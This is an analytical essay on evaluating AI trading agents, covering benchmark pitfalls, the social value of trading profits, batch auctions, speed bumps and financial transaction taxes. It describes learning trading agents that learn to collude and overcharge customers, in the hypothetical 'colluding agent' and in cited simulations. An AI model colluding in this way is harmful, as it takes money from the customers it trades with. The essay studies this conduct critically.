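*Total return* is the percentage growth of an agent's account, and *maximum drawdown* is the account's largest percentage fall from an earlier peak. If an account grows from $100,000 to $130,000 and then drops to $104,000, its total return is 4% and its maximum drawdown is 20%. Developers also use the Sharpe ratio. An agent that gains 0.05% on an average day, with a standard deviation of 1%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of √252 × 0.05 ÷ 1, or about 0.8, if there are 252 trading days in a year.

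Estimating these numbers reliably takes a lot of data. *EvolveTrade* (2026) evaluates agents over one month at a time. A Sharpe ratio from a single month has a standard error of about 3.5, so an agent with no skill would score above 2 more than a quarter of the time.

*From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark on Chinese shares, also records how much an agent trades, how much cash it holds, and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. These measures still describe only the agent and its account.

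### Luck, leaks and rising markets

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six language models on rta-bench-1, which replays the American stock market in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Each agent starts with $100,000. After every fifth trading day, it reads recent prices and headlines and chooses among 56 large companies. Its orders go through at the next morning's opening price, with realistic costs.

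A trading rule can look profitable in a test only because it trades on news before publication, which no real trader could do. One simple rule buys a share for a day after good company news and bets against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, the rule gained 0.32% per trade, because it could trade at the 4 p.m. close on headlines published that evening. When the rule could use each headline only after its publication minute and had to trade at the next opening price, it lost 0.067% per trade.

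Models may also have memorized the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether shares rose or fell in 20-day windows from 2022, without giving it any data. It answered correctly for 75% of the windows, whereas always guessing the more common direction would have been right for 53%. The benchmark therefore runs each period both with real names and with names and dates hidden.

The agents' returns mostly depended on how much stock they held and of what kind. A portfolio's *beta* is its sensitivity to the whole market, and its *alpha* is the return left after subtracting what this and similar exposures earned. Across 91 runs, no alpha was significantly different from zero, and the average was −2.3% a year. All six models lost less than the market in 2022, but on an average day they had less than half their money in shares.

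Changing only the random seed moved a model's return by 5.2 percentage points on average. One year's alpha typically had a standard error of 7.2 points. If a firm's returns varied that much, and its agent earned an alpha of $1 million on $20 million, or 5%, in a year, the firm couldn't tell that alpha from luck.

The actively trading agents preferred shares with good news. But when Wang removed the headlines for two of the models, or replaced them with another company's, those models' returns didn't measurably change. All six models tested were small or mid-size, so the strongest models available might do better.

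Raw returns from other tests need the same caution. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a paper-trading account gained 34.5% in under six months, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. The account also had a larger drawdown than the fund. It was running on fixed fallback rules, so its return is no evidence that the system's language models were any good.

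*PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replays trading in prediction markets. In one comparison, a small OpenAI model lost 2.77% and an agent that traded at random lost 0.13%. The random agent did better only because it traded less. It traded 83 contracts, compared with the model's 2,077, and lost slightly more per contract, about 6.2 cents against 5.3.

Results with real money are no more encouraging. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) follows 3,505 agents that traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days and finds no sign that they could predict which way prices would move.

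### What a perfect performance score would leave out

A benchmark that completely removed luck, leaks and market exposure would measure private gain very well, but it still wouldn't measure social value. In a replay, nobody is on the other side of the trade. Wang's benchmark charges an agent for pushing the price against itself, but no other trader gains or loses, and no company sees the new price.

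Live trading affects other people, but a leaderboard normally records only the agent's account. Chen and colleagues argue that a return depends on both the agent and the market, although benchmarks credit it to the agent alone. In their simulation of a jointly designed market, the same agents gained or lost depending on the trading rule.

Adjusting an agent's return for market exposure can even remove the part that is easiest to defend. Shareholders bear a risk that others would rather avoid, and on average they earn something for it. The remaining return, alpha, could come from a discovery, but it could also come from a speed race or a cartel.

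A few researchers have begun to measure the market as well as the agent. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three kinds of reinforcement learners and compared their results with episodes of market stress in a pilot on cryptocurrency data. Agents that followed the herd produced episodes most often and manipulators least often, but the manipulators' episodes lasted longest. A score that only counted episodes would therefore have made the manipulators look safest.

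### Six questions about a profit

The accounting of transfers, new surplus and costs suggests what to ask about an agent that makes money:

1. Would its information have become public anyway, and how soon?
2. Could anyone have used the information to make a better decision in the meantime?
3. Who lost money to the agent, and did they get a service in return?
4. What resources did the agent use, and what did it cause others to spend?
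5. Would the profit survive if rivals were equally fast?
6. Did prices become more accurate, or trading cheaper?

No single test can show whether a trading agent's profit reflects social value. For example, a cartel can keep its profit against equally fast rivals without creating value, while a trader who exposes a fraud creates value but takes money from people who get nothing in return.

### Four agents that each earn $1 million

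**The speed racer** takes $2.5 million from market makers with stale quotes and spends $1.5 million on connections and staff. The news it trades on is already public, nobody makes an investment decision in the microseconds it saves, and the market makers get no service. With equally fast rivals, the agent would win only its share of the races. It creates no surplus, so society loses the $1.5 million.

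This assumes that no other firm would have spent the same amount if this one hadn't. If another firm would have, shutting down this one agent would save nothing, but ending the race would still save money.

**The fraud finder** spends $400,000 comparing a company's invoices with shipping records and finds that much of its revenue is fake. It bets against the shares and makes $1.4 million from the people who buy them. The company was about to raise $20 million from new investors and would have wasted half of it. The fall in the share price stops the fundraising, which saves $10 million.

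If the fraud would have come to light before the sale anyway, the same trades would have cost society $400,000. The verdict also assumes that investors cancelled because of the price. Adverse selection may temporarily reduce liquidity even as the price becomes more accurate.

A bond dealer buys a rarely traded bond from funds that need cash and holds it until another buyer turns up. Prompt trading is worth $5 million to the dealer's customers, who pay $3 million for it through the spread. The dealer's costs are $2 million. It would earn this even if its rivals were faster, because customers pay it to hold the bonds.

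This assumes that nobody else would have made the trades. If another dealer would have made them at a cost of $2.1 million, the agent adds only $100,000 of social value, and most of its profit would otherwise have gone to that dealer.

**The colluding agent** is a market maker that has learned, along with its rivals, to charge 5 cents a share more than it would under competition. Customers trade 20 million shares with it, so they pay an extra $1 million. They would have traded another 4 million shares at the competitive price, gaining an average of 2.5 cents a share, so society loses $100,000.

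That verdict comes from comparing collusion with competition. The agent could easily be useful compared with having no market maker. The verdict also assumes that the extra profit doesn't pay for anything valuable, such as research or staying in the market during a crisis.

| Millions of dollars | Speed racer | Fraud finder | Bond dealer | Colluding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers received | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
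| Agent's share of new surplus | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Agent's own costs | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 (the competitive spread covers them) |
| **Private gain** | **1.0** | **1.0** | **1.0** | **1.0** |
| New surplus for other people | 0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| **Social value** | **−1.5** | **9.6** | **3.0** | **−0.1** |

Collusion does less damage than the speed race here because it mostly transfers money from some people to others. Someone who cares about who gets the money could reasonably consider collusion worse.

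The speed racer would probably have a higher Sharpe ratio than the two useful agents. It makes a tiny profit thousands of times, so its results are steady. The fraud finder may wait months for one large gain while its bet loses money, and the bond dealer has to hold bonds whose prices can fall.

### A profit that the questions can't settle

Suppose an agent studies satellite images of a large copper mine and works out that production has dropped. It buys copper futures and earns $1 million as the price rises, six weeks before the mine's owner reports the problem. During those weeks, another company decides to reopen an old mine, and a cable maker that had planned to fix its copper price for the year now has to pay more to do so.

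The agent may have created a lot of value if the higher price persuaded the company to reopen its mine six weeks sooner, but it created none if the managers had already decided to do so. Meanwhile, the cable maker has lost the chance to insure against the bad news, which is the Hirshleifer effect. Adding these up requires knowing what both companies would have done at the old price, which the managers themselves may not know, so it is unclear even whether the agent created or destroyed value overall.

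### What exchanges and regulators can check

Exchanges and regulators hold records that can answer parts of all six questions, some of them much better than others.

| Question | What records can show | What nobody observes |
|---|---|---|
| When would the news have come out? | The time between the trade and the announcement | When a hidden fraud would otherwise have surfaced |
| Could anyone act on it? | What companies did after the price moved | What they would have done at the old price |
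| Who lost, and did they get a service? | Which accounts traded with the agent, and how they did | What a prompt trade was worth to them |
| What resources did it take? | Firms' spending, if a regulator can demand the figures | What rivals would have spent without the agent |
| Would the profit survive equal speed? | Who else tried to make the trade, and how late they were | Who else would have tried if they had understood the news |
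| Did prices or liquidity improve? | Spreads, and whether price changes lasted | Spreads and prices without the agent |

Speed races are the easiest case. The failed messages in the London data show that a rival was usually only microseconds behind, so we can almost see what would have happened without the winner. For scheduled news, a regulator can compare the time of a trade with the time of the release.

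An agent's effect on liquidity is harder to measure because spreads change for many reasons. An exchange could create a comparison like the one in the New York study by keeping an agent out of the market on randomly chosen days. That would work only for an agent large enough to affect the spread, and rivals might behave differently if they knew the schedule.

Before an agent trades, developers can also delay its news by a millisecond, a minute and a day to see when the profit disappears. A profit that disappears after a millisecond's delay depends on speed. If it survives a month's delay, it could still come from foreknowledge, but there is time for someone to act.

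None of these checks shows whether a company invested better. Even Kurlat's ratio of social to private value depends on a theoretical model.

### Why trade in goods is easier to score

When people trade goods, researchers can ask them what they want and compare it with what they get. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tried this with 69 of the AI company's employees, using its Claude models to buy and sell personal belongings for them. After a short interview with each person, the agents negotiated without further human help. In the version that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

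In two parallel versions of the experiment, each person had an even chance of getting the stronger model, Opus 4.5, or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. These price differences are transfers between buyers and sellers. Opus users also completed about two more deals each, which could be new surplus, unless those deals came at the expense of people with Haiku.

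Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was neutral. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these versions and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. So people's satisfaction wasn't a good guide to whether their agent had got them a good price.

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured preferences more directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. The employees also ranked ten books themselves. The agents ranked 61% of book pairs the same way their owners did, compared with 50% expected by chance.

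According to Chen and colleagues, the 201 participants scored 0.55 on their own rankings, out of an attainable 0.89. Imprecise representation of their preferences caused 85% of the shortfall. By that breakdown, agents that knew exactly what people wanted would have reached about 0.84 without trading any better.

The "attainable" score makes this especially useful. Because the researchers knew how people ranked the books, they could work out a better allocation and measure how far the market fell short of it. They could also separate bad trading from bad information about what people wanted.

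No such ranking exists for most financial trades, because everyone prefers more money to less. A pension fund that urgently needs cash and a speculator who has misjudged the price can sell the same shares at the same moment, and their trades look identical. Their reasons for selling differ, but exchanges don't record them.

AI trading agents could make some of those reasons for trading easier to find. The users in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* gave their agents written strategies, and a client might also write that she is selling to buy a house or to insure a crop. With her permission, a researcher could use such instructions to estimate what the trade was worth to the client, but not the price she would have got from someone else.

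## Batch auctions, speed bumps and other trading rules

An agent trained to make a profit learns whatever behavior is profitable in its market. An ordinary exchange handles orders one at a time as they arrive, so traders can make money by being first. If the exchange handled orders differently, an agent with the same goal would learn to trade differently.

Budish and colleagues proposed the *frequent batch auction* as a remedy for speed races. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and clears them together at one price.

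### How a batch auction works

Suppose five orders for a share arrive during one interval, and none of the traders can see the others' orders. A fund wants 300 shares and will pay up to $100.03. Two trading firms want 150 each and will pay up to $100.00. One seller offers 200 shares for at least $99.98, and another offers 200 for at least $100.00. When the interval ends, the exchange adds up the orders at each price:

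| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99.99 | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| **$100.00** | **600** | **400** | **400** |
| $100.01 | 300 | 400 | 300 |

More shares can trade at $100.00 than at any other price, so everyone trades at that price, including the fund that would have paid more and the seller who would have accepted less. The fund gets all 300 of its shares because it bid above $100.00. That leaves 100 shares for the two trading firms, which bid exactly $100.00 and want 300 between them. As *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, the exchange divides these in proportion to order size, regardless of when the orders arrived. Each firm gets 50 shares, even if one sent its order 90 milliseconds before the other.

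### Why a tiny lead loses its value

In the stale-quote example from the speed races, a market maker is offering 100 shares at $100.01 when the futures price jumps, and the shares are now worth $100.10. On a continuous exchange, who gains depends on whose message arrives first. If the exchange instead holds an auction every 100 milliseconds and the jump comes 40 milliseconds into the interval, the market maker can still cancel in the remaining 60 milliseconds, even if the snipers' orders arrive first.

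Speed still helps if the jump comes right at the end of the interval between auctions. Suppose snipers react in 50 microseconds and the market maker in 60. The snipers can get their orders into the auction while the market maker is too late to cancel only if the jump comes between 60 and 50 microseconds before the auction. That 10-microsecond window is one ten-thousandth of the interval.

Even then, the snipers have to bid against each other. If five of them each want the 100 shares and will pay up to $100.10, demand exceeds supply at any lower price. The auction price therefore rises to about $100.10, and the market maker gets what the shares are worth. This protects the market maker only if there are at least two snipers, since a single fast firm could still buy at $100.01.

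Batch auctions do much less to reduce the advantage of a longer head start. The firms that paid to see the Michigan sentiment index two seconds early could have traded in about twenty auctions before others saw it, although their bidding would probably have moved the price in the first one. A firm that uses a language model to interpret a headline hours before other investors understand it would also keep its advantage.

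Batch auctions do not prevent collusion either. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, the agents submitted their orders at the same time and traded at one price each period, as in a batch auction, and they still learned to trade less than they would if they were competing.

### What waiting costs

The interval between batch auctions must be long enough that small differences in speed don't matter. *Optimal auction duration* (2019) attributes an estimate of at least about 100 milliseconds to Budish and colleagues. But longer intervals make traders wait, and prices can become outdated between auctions. As the interval gets longer, the combined harm from speed differences, waiting and outdated prices therefore falls at first and then rises.

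A rough calculation suggests how large the gap is between the two problems. If a $100 share typically moves 1% over a trading day of eight and a half hours, and its moves are independent from one moment to the next, it typically moves about 0.2 cents in 100 milliseconds and 10 cents in five minutes. With a 2-cent spread, the risk of waiting 100 milliseconds is small, about a tenth of the spread, while the risk of waiting five minutes is about five times the spread.

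Batch auctions also make hedging harder. An options market maker that has just sold an option may want to buy the underlying shares immediately, but it has to wait for the next auction, doesn't know the price in advance, and may get only some of the shares it wanted. If it trades hundreds of related contracts, these small risks add up, and it may charge its customers more.

*Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) describes a study that used real data to estimate the effects of switching German electricity trading from continuous trading to frequent batch auctions. Trading volume would fall, but prices would be less noisy and closer to fundamental value, and trading would cost less. The lower volume could be a loss if some useful trades no longer happened. The estimate also can't fully predict how traders would change their orders under the new rule.

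Traders who want an immediate trade may also move to a rival exchange that still trades continuously, and the speed race may move with them. *SMSG advice to ESMA on its Call for Evidence* (2026), from the Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group, warns that any new restriction in the EU risks sending trading elsewhere. More than half of the trading in EU shares comes from investors outside the EU, who can use other countries' venues. When British and EU rules on *dark pools* (venues that hide orders before they trade) diverged in early 2021, some trading in EU shares moved to dark pools in Britain for a while.

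### Batch auctions in Taiwan and Europe

Taiwan did the opposite of what Budish and colleagues recommend. On 23 March 2020, its stock exchange switched from auctions every few seconds to continuous trading. A simple comparison of spreads before and after the switch would mostly measure the pandemic panic and the recovery, because share prices around the world were then near the bottom of the crash. At almost any other time, the switch would have been a very good test of the rule's effect, because a whole national market changed on one day.

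In Europe, batch auctions run alongside continuous trading. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) notes that they are concentrated on a few venues, particularly the exchange operator Cboe's periodic auction book. An auction there starts only when someone sends a first order, so a rarely traded share may go a long time between auctions.

Their share of trading has grown. The European exchanges' trade body, FESE (2019), put it at around 2% in January 2019. The Stakeholder Group, citing ESMA's data, put it at 3.1% in 2022 and 6.2% in 2025, though FESE's figure may have been calculated differently.

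Some of this growth had little to do with speed. New EU rules in 2018 limited trading in dark pools, and FESE agreed with ESMA that much of the early growth came from shares in which dark trading had been suspended. Investors may have needed another place to trade those shares.

That explanation works less well for recent years. The Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group notes that batch auctions grew at a similar pace in Britain, which had dropped its limit on dark trading. It suggests that traders are partly attracted by the auctions' random length. If traders don't know exactly when an auction will end, a fast firm can't safely wait until the last microsecond to send or cancel an order. The group asks ESMA to study this possible explanation further.

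Some investors in Europe choose batch auctions when they can. This doesn't show what would happen if a batch auction replaced the continuous market, because market makers there still have to protect their continuous quotes from snipers. Traders in the auctions can also use prices in the continuous market to judge what a share is worth, so the auctions may depend on the market they would replace.

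### The move to the closing auction

A much older batch auction sets the official closing price at the end of each trading day. On Euronext Amsterdam, much of the trading in large companies' shares moved from the continuous order book to this auction. The earlier figures from that exchange come from *Artificial intelligence and financial markets*, an ECB discussion paper by Cartea, Colliard and colleagues (2026).

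For the EU as a whole, the closing auction accounts for less of the change:

| Share of EU share trading | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous trading with public quotes | 54.4% | 44.6% |
| Closing and intraday auctions | 18.0% | 19.3% |
| Frequent batch auctions | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Systematic internalisers (firms that trade with clients from their own account) | 5.4% | 8.9% |

Continuous trading lost 9.8 percentage points, while closing and intraday auctions together gained only 1.3. Frequent batch auctions gained more than twice as much.

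Starting in 2022 probably exaggerates the decline, because markets were unusually volatile that year and traders tend to prefer the certainty of continuous trading when prices move a lot. The Stakeholder Group therefore wants ESMA to go back to 2018.

Figures from the main exchange alone can also overstate the closing auction's share of trading, because continuous trading has spread to rival venues. On the main French exchange, the closing auction's share rose from 36% in 2018 to 53% in 2025 for companies in the CAC 40, an index of the largest French companies, according to the AMF. But across all venues, only about a third of trading in these shares took place at the close. The Amsterdam figures could overstate the auction's share in the same way.

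Index funds explain only part of the shift to closing auctions. They own more than 20% of the American stock market and about 8% of the eurozone's, yet closing auctions account for about 20% of public exchange trading in the United States and 30% in the EU. The Stakeholder Group thinks the way funds are set up matters. European funds often take in cash and buy shares at the close, while American funds more often accept shares instead of cash.

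Accounting rules may have had an effect too. Since January 2025, EU fund managers have had to report their *slippage*, the difference between the price when an order arrives and the price at which it trades. Some then moved away from continuous trading, which they regarded as costly partly because more proprietary trading firms were active there. This is some evidence that investors want to avoid those firms, but the rule can't explain a trend that started years before it took effect.

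Trading at the close seems to be cheaper than continuous trading. The TRADE's *Euronext study reveals continuous cost of trading is three times higher* describes Euronext's analysis of 160 shares from November 2019 to January 2020. An order for 3% of a day's volume cost 3.7 basis points at the close (€370 on a €1 million order) and 13.9 in continuous trading (€1,390). However, Euronext compared actual costs at the close with costs that academic models predict for continuous trading, so some of the gap could come from the models.

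The AMF found no lasting deterioration in liquidity, volatility or price formation between 2018 and 2025, apart from periods of exceptional stress. This is evidence against the concern that prices will be poor for the rest of the day if most trading happens in the last few minutes. Banks do most of the trading at the close and high-speed traders dominate the continuous session, although they have been trading more at the close.

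Some venues now let investors trade at Euronext's closing price without sending an order to the auction that sets it. This is harmless and convenient for each investor. But if most investors did this, the official price would depend on few orders and would be easier to manipulate. The vast majority of closing trades still go through the auction.

### Delaying everyone or only some traders

A *speed bump* delays some or all messages before the exchange processes them, but keeps trading continuous. The American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds.

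Delaying everyone equally doesn't change who wins a race. Suppose a sniper's order takes 50 microseconds to reach the exchange and the market maker's cancellation takes 60:

| Rule | Sniper's order takes effect after | Cancellation takes effect after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 50 µs | 60 µs | Sniper wins by 10 µs |
| 350 µs for every message | 400 µs | 410 µs | Sniper wins by 10 µs |
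| 350 µs only for orders that accept a quote | 400 µs | 60 µs | Market maker wins by 340 µs |

IEX's delay instead protects orders that traders have asked the exchange to keep in line with the best prices on other markets. IEX updates these orders without the delay, so their prices have usually moved by the time a sniper's delayed order arrives. Market makers that update their own quotes don't get this protection.

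The selective delay in the last row also protects ordinary quotes. In London, the winner of a race beat the first loser by an average of 79 microseconds, so a delay of a few hundred microseconds would have protected market makers in many races.

But a market maker can also use the extra time against ordinary investors. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 10,000 shares and sends orders to five exchanges at once. The market maker sees the first trades and cancels its quote on the delayed exchange before the fund's order takes effect there. The fund then has to buy the remaining shares at a worse price.

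The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a selective, random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds in 2015. *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017) found that liquidity providers on Alpha used the delay to avoid large orders spread across several exchanges, and that trading became more expensive elsewhere. However, *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), a Bank of Canada paper, found no evidence that trading costs changed across the whole market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate. The Canadian case is a reason to doubt that protecting market makers automatically helps their customers.

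Market makers still have a reason to race under either kind of speed bump. On a continuous exchange, if two of them offer the same price, the first in the queue trades first, so they compete on speed when the price changes and a new queue forms. A batch auction also removes this reason to race if it divides shares in proportion to order size.

### Why exchanges may keep selling speed

*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that major exchanges have not replaced continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. If batch auctions would save investors so much money, one would expect some exchange to offer them and win customers.

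Exchanges earn money from trades and from selling fast data feeds and space for computers next to their own. Firms pay more for these services when a few microseconds decide who profits. Suppose speed races on an exchange cost investors $100 million a year, and the exchange earns $30 million a year from these services. Batch auctions would save investors the $100 million, but the exchange would lose its $30 million.

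In principle, the exchange could charge investors another $40 million in trading fees and still leave them $60 million better off. But a rival could copy the auction and charge less. Competition would then push fees back down, and the exchange would have given up its speed business for little extra fee revenue. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) make this argument more generally in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*.

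A new exchange that doesn't make money from selling speed has less to lose, but it first has to attract people to a market with few other traders. It could also lose its advantage if established exchanges copied it. An established exchange has the easier option of adding auctions while keeping its continuous market open, as Cboe did with its periodic auctions in Europe. In 2016, Budish urged American regulators to consider batch auctions. That seems sensible if no exchange has enough reason to switch alone.

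### A simulated market for AI agents

Most of this evidence comes from markets where people and conventional algorithms trade. According to Chen and colleagues, Cartea and colleagues call the design of rules for markets populated by AI agents important and largely unstudied. Chen and colleagues also cite Cartea and colleagues for the claim that no existing mechanism aligns private profit with social value.

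In November 2026, Chen and colleagues published a simulation of a *HyperMarket*, their term for a market in which learning agents perform some of the market's functions, such as supplying liquidity or gathering evidence. Each run had up to 60 contracts on whether a dataset would come out within 12 days. Ten people had a strong agent, ten had a weak one, and ten slow traders had no agent and could trade in only 30% of the steps. A sponsor had a fixed budget for finding evidence, supplying liquidity and checking outcomes.

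Chen and colleagues scored the market as a whole, giving credit for final prices that were more accurate than the starting ones and deducting half a point for each contract that paid out on the wrong outcome. They wrote down their predictions before running anything and tested each design on 40 new runs. They repeated part of the test with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5, which read artificial news stories and estimated the odds.

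| Effect of batch clearing | Simple programmed agents, 40 runs | Claude agents, 6 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Market score | From 2.53 to 4.69 | Up by 1.09 |
| Slow traders' average profit | From −3.4 to +9.2 | Down by 0.83 |

With the simple agents, batch clearing turned the slow traders' losses into profits, but it made no difference when there were no slow traders. The set-up explains this. In the continuous version, agents always traded before the slow traders in each step, and a batch auction removed that advantage.

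The Claude models' estimates were more moderate, so their agents didn't move prices far before the slow traders arrived. The batch auction therefore had little harm to prevent, and the slow traders did slightly worse with it. Six runs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but they cast doubt on the idea that batch auctions protect slow traders in every market.

Chen and colleagues also compared designing all the market's functions together with designing each one separately for its own goal. Joint design raised the score from 2.62 to 4.69 and did better in 37 of 40 runs. Nearly all of this gain seems to come from the trading rule, because the joint design scored only 2.53 with continuous trading. In the separate design, the exchange chose continuous trading because Chen and colleagues assumed that it wanted as much volume as possible. That assumption is plausible, but it largely determines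 the result.

The payment rule for the monitoring agent had a smaller effect on the score. Paying the agent only for new evidence stopped it from posting copies, which had wasted reviewers' time. The rule also prevented about 1.4 wrong payouts per run, which is worth 0.7 points. But the total score rose by only 0.09, so the part that measures prices must have fallen by about 0.6. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated reports result largely from how they built the simulation.

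The payment rule also affected how much a better agent was worth to its owner. In the simulation's units, people represented by Sonnet earned 12.5 more per run than people represented by Haiku when the monitor was paid for new evidence, but only about 2.9 more when it was paid per report, a gap small enough to be chance. The experiment doesn't identify the cause. It is unlikely that Haiku mistook copies for new evidence, because the copies barely changed either model's accuracy.

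A simulation like this can show that a rule can have an effect and that the effect depends on who is trading, but not how large the effect would be on a real exchange, because Chen and colleagues chose every number in it. The Claude agents also couldn't respond to the rules, because the researchers recorded the agents' estimates once and reused them under every design. This made the comparisons cleaner but left out any new strategy that an agent might learn in a batch auction.

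An exchange could test batch auctions by moving some of its listed shares, chosen at random, to them for several months and comparing those shares with the rest. It could use spreads to check whether trading became cheaper and failed messages to check whether the races stopped. But firms would probably keep their fast connections for the shares that still traded continuously.

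## Transaction taxes and earlier disclosure

Batch auctions weaken the advantage of being slightly faster and leave most other trading alone. A transaction tax is much less selective because it makes every trade it covers more expensive, whatever the trader's reason.

The economist James Tobin proposed a tax on currency trading in a 1972 speech to make exchange rates less volatile. After the 1987 crash, Joseph Stiglitz, and separately Lawrence and Victoria Summers, argued for taxing other financial trades as well. They thought that too much trading came from people who moved prices without having any real information, and that a small tax would discourage these people while hardly affecting long-term investors. With a 0.1% tax on purchases, someone who keeps shares for ten years pays an average of 0.01% a year, while someone who reinvests the same money every trading day pays about 25% a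 year.

Opponents reply that even badly informed traders make a market more liquid. If these traders leave, trading against a wrong price becomes more expensive, so prices could become more volatile.

### Which trades a tax stops

Suppose the tax is 0.1%, so buying $1 million of shares costs an extra $1,000:

| Reason for buying | Worth to the buyer before tax | New surplus | What the buyer does |
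|---|---|---|---|
| News a second early | $500 | $0 | Doesn't buy |
| Reducing a risk | $500 | $500 | Doesn't buy |
| News a day early | $20,000 | $0 | Buys anyway |

Stopping the first trade costs society nothing and may reduce spending on computers. Stopping the second loses $500 of real benefit. The third trade survives because the tax stops only trades with a small private gain, and the size of that gain is a poor measure of a trade's social value.

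A tax on market makers would be especially costly. In the London data, investors paid an average spread of about 3 basis points. A market maker that had to pay 10 basis points on every purchase would need a spread of about 13 to earn the same.

### The best tax when some trades are bets

*Optimal Financial Transaction Taxes* (Dávila, 2020) studies a market where some people trade to share risk or raise cash and others trade because they disagree. As in the belief-neutral test, a regulator judges everyone's welfare by a single belief.

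Suppose a contract costs $100 and pays whatever a share is worth next year. A buyer expects $101 and a seller expects $99, and neither has any other reason to trade. Each contract adds to the risk they both bear, so they keep trading until the added risk offsets the $1 each expects to gain. Under any single belief about the share's value, one trader's expected gain is the other's expected loss, so the last contract leaves them $2 worse off together because of the risk it adds.

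A hedger also trades until one more contract isn't worth buying, but that contract really is worth about zero to the hedger. So when a small tax stops these last trades, hedgers lose almost nothing and bettors save $2 each. Dávila proves that if people's beliefs are unrelated to their other reasons for trading, some tax is therefore better than none, however few bettors there are.

That condition can fail. Employees who are too optimistic about their own company, for example, sell too few of its shares, even though selling would reduce their risk. A tax would make them sell even fewer, so in a market full of such people a subsidy would be better.

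For small taxes, Dávila derives an approximation:

**best tax ≈ share of trading that comes from disagreement ÷ fall in trading per percentage point of tax**

If 30% of trading comes from disagreement, and a 0.2% tax reduces trading by 20%, the best tax is about 0.3%. The full model gives 0.37%, but small changes in the assumptions matter a lot:

| Trading that comes from disagreement | Initial fall in trading per 0.1% of tax | Best tax |
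|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.11% |
| 30% | 10% | 0.37% |
| 60% | 10% | 1.05% |
| 30% | 5% | 0.75% |
| 30% | 15% | 0.23% |

A regulator can estimate the second column by watching what happens when a tax changes. The first column is much harder to measure. Dávila's 30% is the midpoint between zero and 60%, where 60% is the share of investors' holdings that a detailed statistical model couldn't explain by other motives. The number in the second column is also debatable because it comes from the less actively traded French shares. Trading fell only about half as much across all French shares, and using that figure would double the best tax to 0.75%.

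The regulator could also keep raising the tax until total trading falls to the amount people need for hedging and similar purposes, but it would have to know that amount.

Dávila calculates that a 0.1% tax on American shares would be worth about $24 billion a year. This figure comes from a model in which tax revenue goes back to investors and nobody avoids the tax. If some investors avoided the tax, the best rate would be lower.

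Investors in the model also don't learn from prices, so the tax can't discourage useful research. In Pavan and colleagues' model, where traders do learn from prices and hold no mistaken beliefs, a flat tax on trades reduces welfare. The case for taxing AI trading agents therefore depends partly on whether they mostly bet against each other or gather information.

### How Sweden, France and Italy taxed trades

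From 1984 to 1991, Sweden taxed share trades made through Swedish brokers. Investors could avoid the tax by using a foreign broker, and much of the trading in large Swedish companies moved to London. Dávila cites an estimate that each percentage point of tax reduced turnover by more than 60%, though some of those trades must have happened elsewhere.

France and Italy instead tax trades in shares of companies based there, wherever the trade takes place. *Financial Transaction Tax* (AMAFI, 2025), a study by a French financial industry association, describes the French rules. *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading* (Capelle-Blancard, 2015) describes the original Italian rules, and Clearstream (2026), which settles securities trades, lists the new Italian rates.

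| | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2012 | March 2013 |
| Companies covered | Worth more than €1 billion | Worth more than €500 million |
| Rate on exchanges | 0.2% at first, 0.4% since April 2025 | 0.12% at first, 0.2% since January 2026 |
| Rate off exchanges | The same | About twice as high |
| Derivatives | Not taxed | Fixed charges since September 2013 |
| What counts | Net purchases over the day | Net purchases over the day |
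| Market makers | Exempt | Exempt |

Italy also exempts pension funds. Because both countries tax only net purchases, a firm that buys and sells the same number of shares within a day owes nothing on them. Most speed racing therefore goes untaxed, but an agent that trades on a headline and holds its shares overnight pays the tax.

### What happened to trading and prices

Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, compared taxed French shares with untaxed ones. Trading in the taxed shares fell by about 10% on average. It hardly changed in the most liquid shares, where the exchange paid fast traders to supply liquidity, but fell by 20% in the others, where the market also worked noticeably worse.

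Other studies found less damage. An early ECB comparison with Dutch shares (2013) found no lasting effect on spreads or volatility, probably because market makers were exempt. It used the same method as Colliard and Hoffmann, so it isn't independent evidence. *The Impact of the French Securities Transaction Tax on Market Liquidity* (Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk, 2014) also found less trading but no effect on volatility or on how far orders moved prices. Eichfelder, Noack and Noth (2022) found weak evidence of lower volatility and no significant effect on how efficiently prices reflected information.

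AMAFI found that trading in taxed French shares fell after the 2025 increase, while trading in smaller, untaxed ones rose. Spreads widened when France announced the increase, then returned to levels similar to those in other countries. This comparison is less reliable than the one from 2012 because AMAFI opposes the tax and the new rate took effect just as American tariffs threw markets into turmoil.

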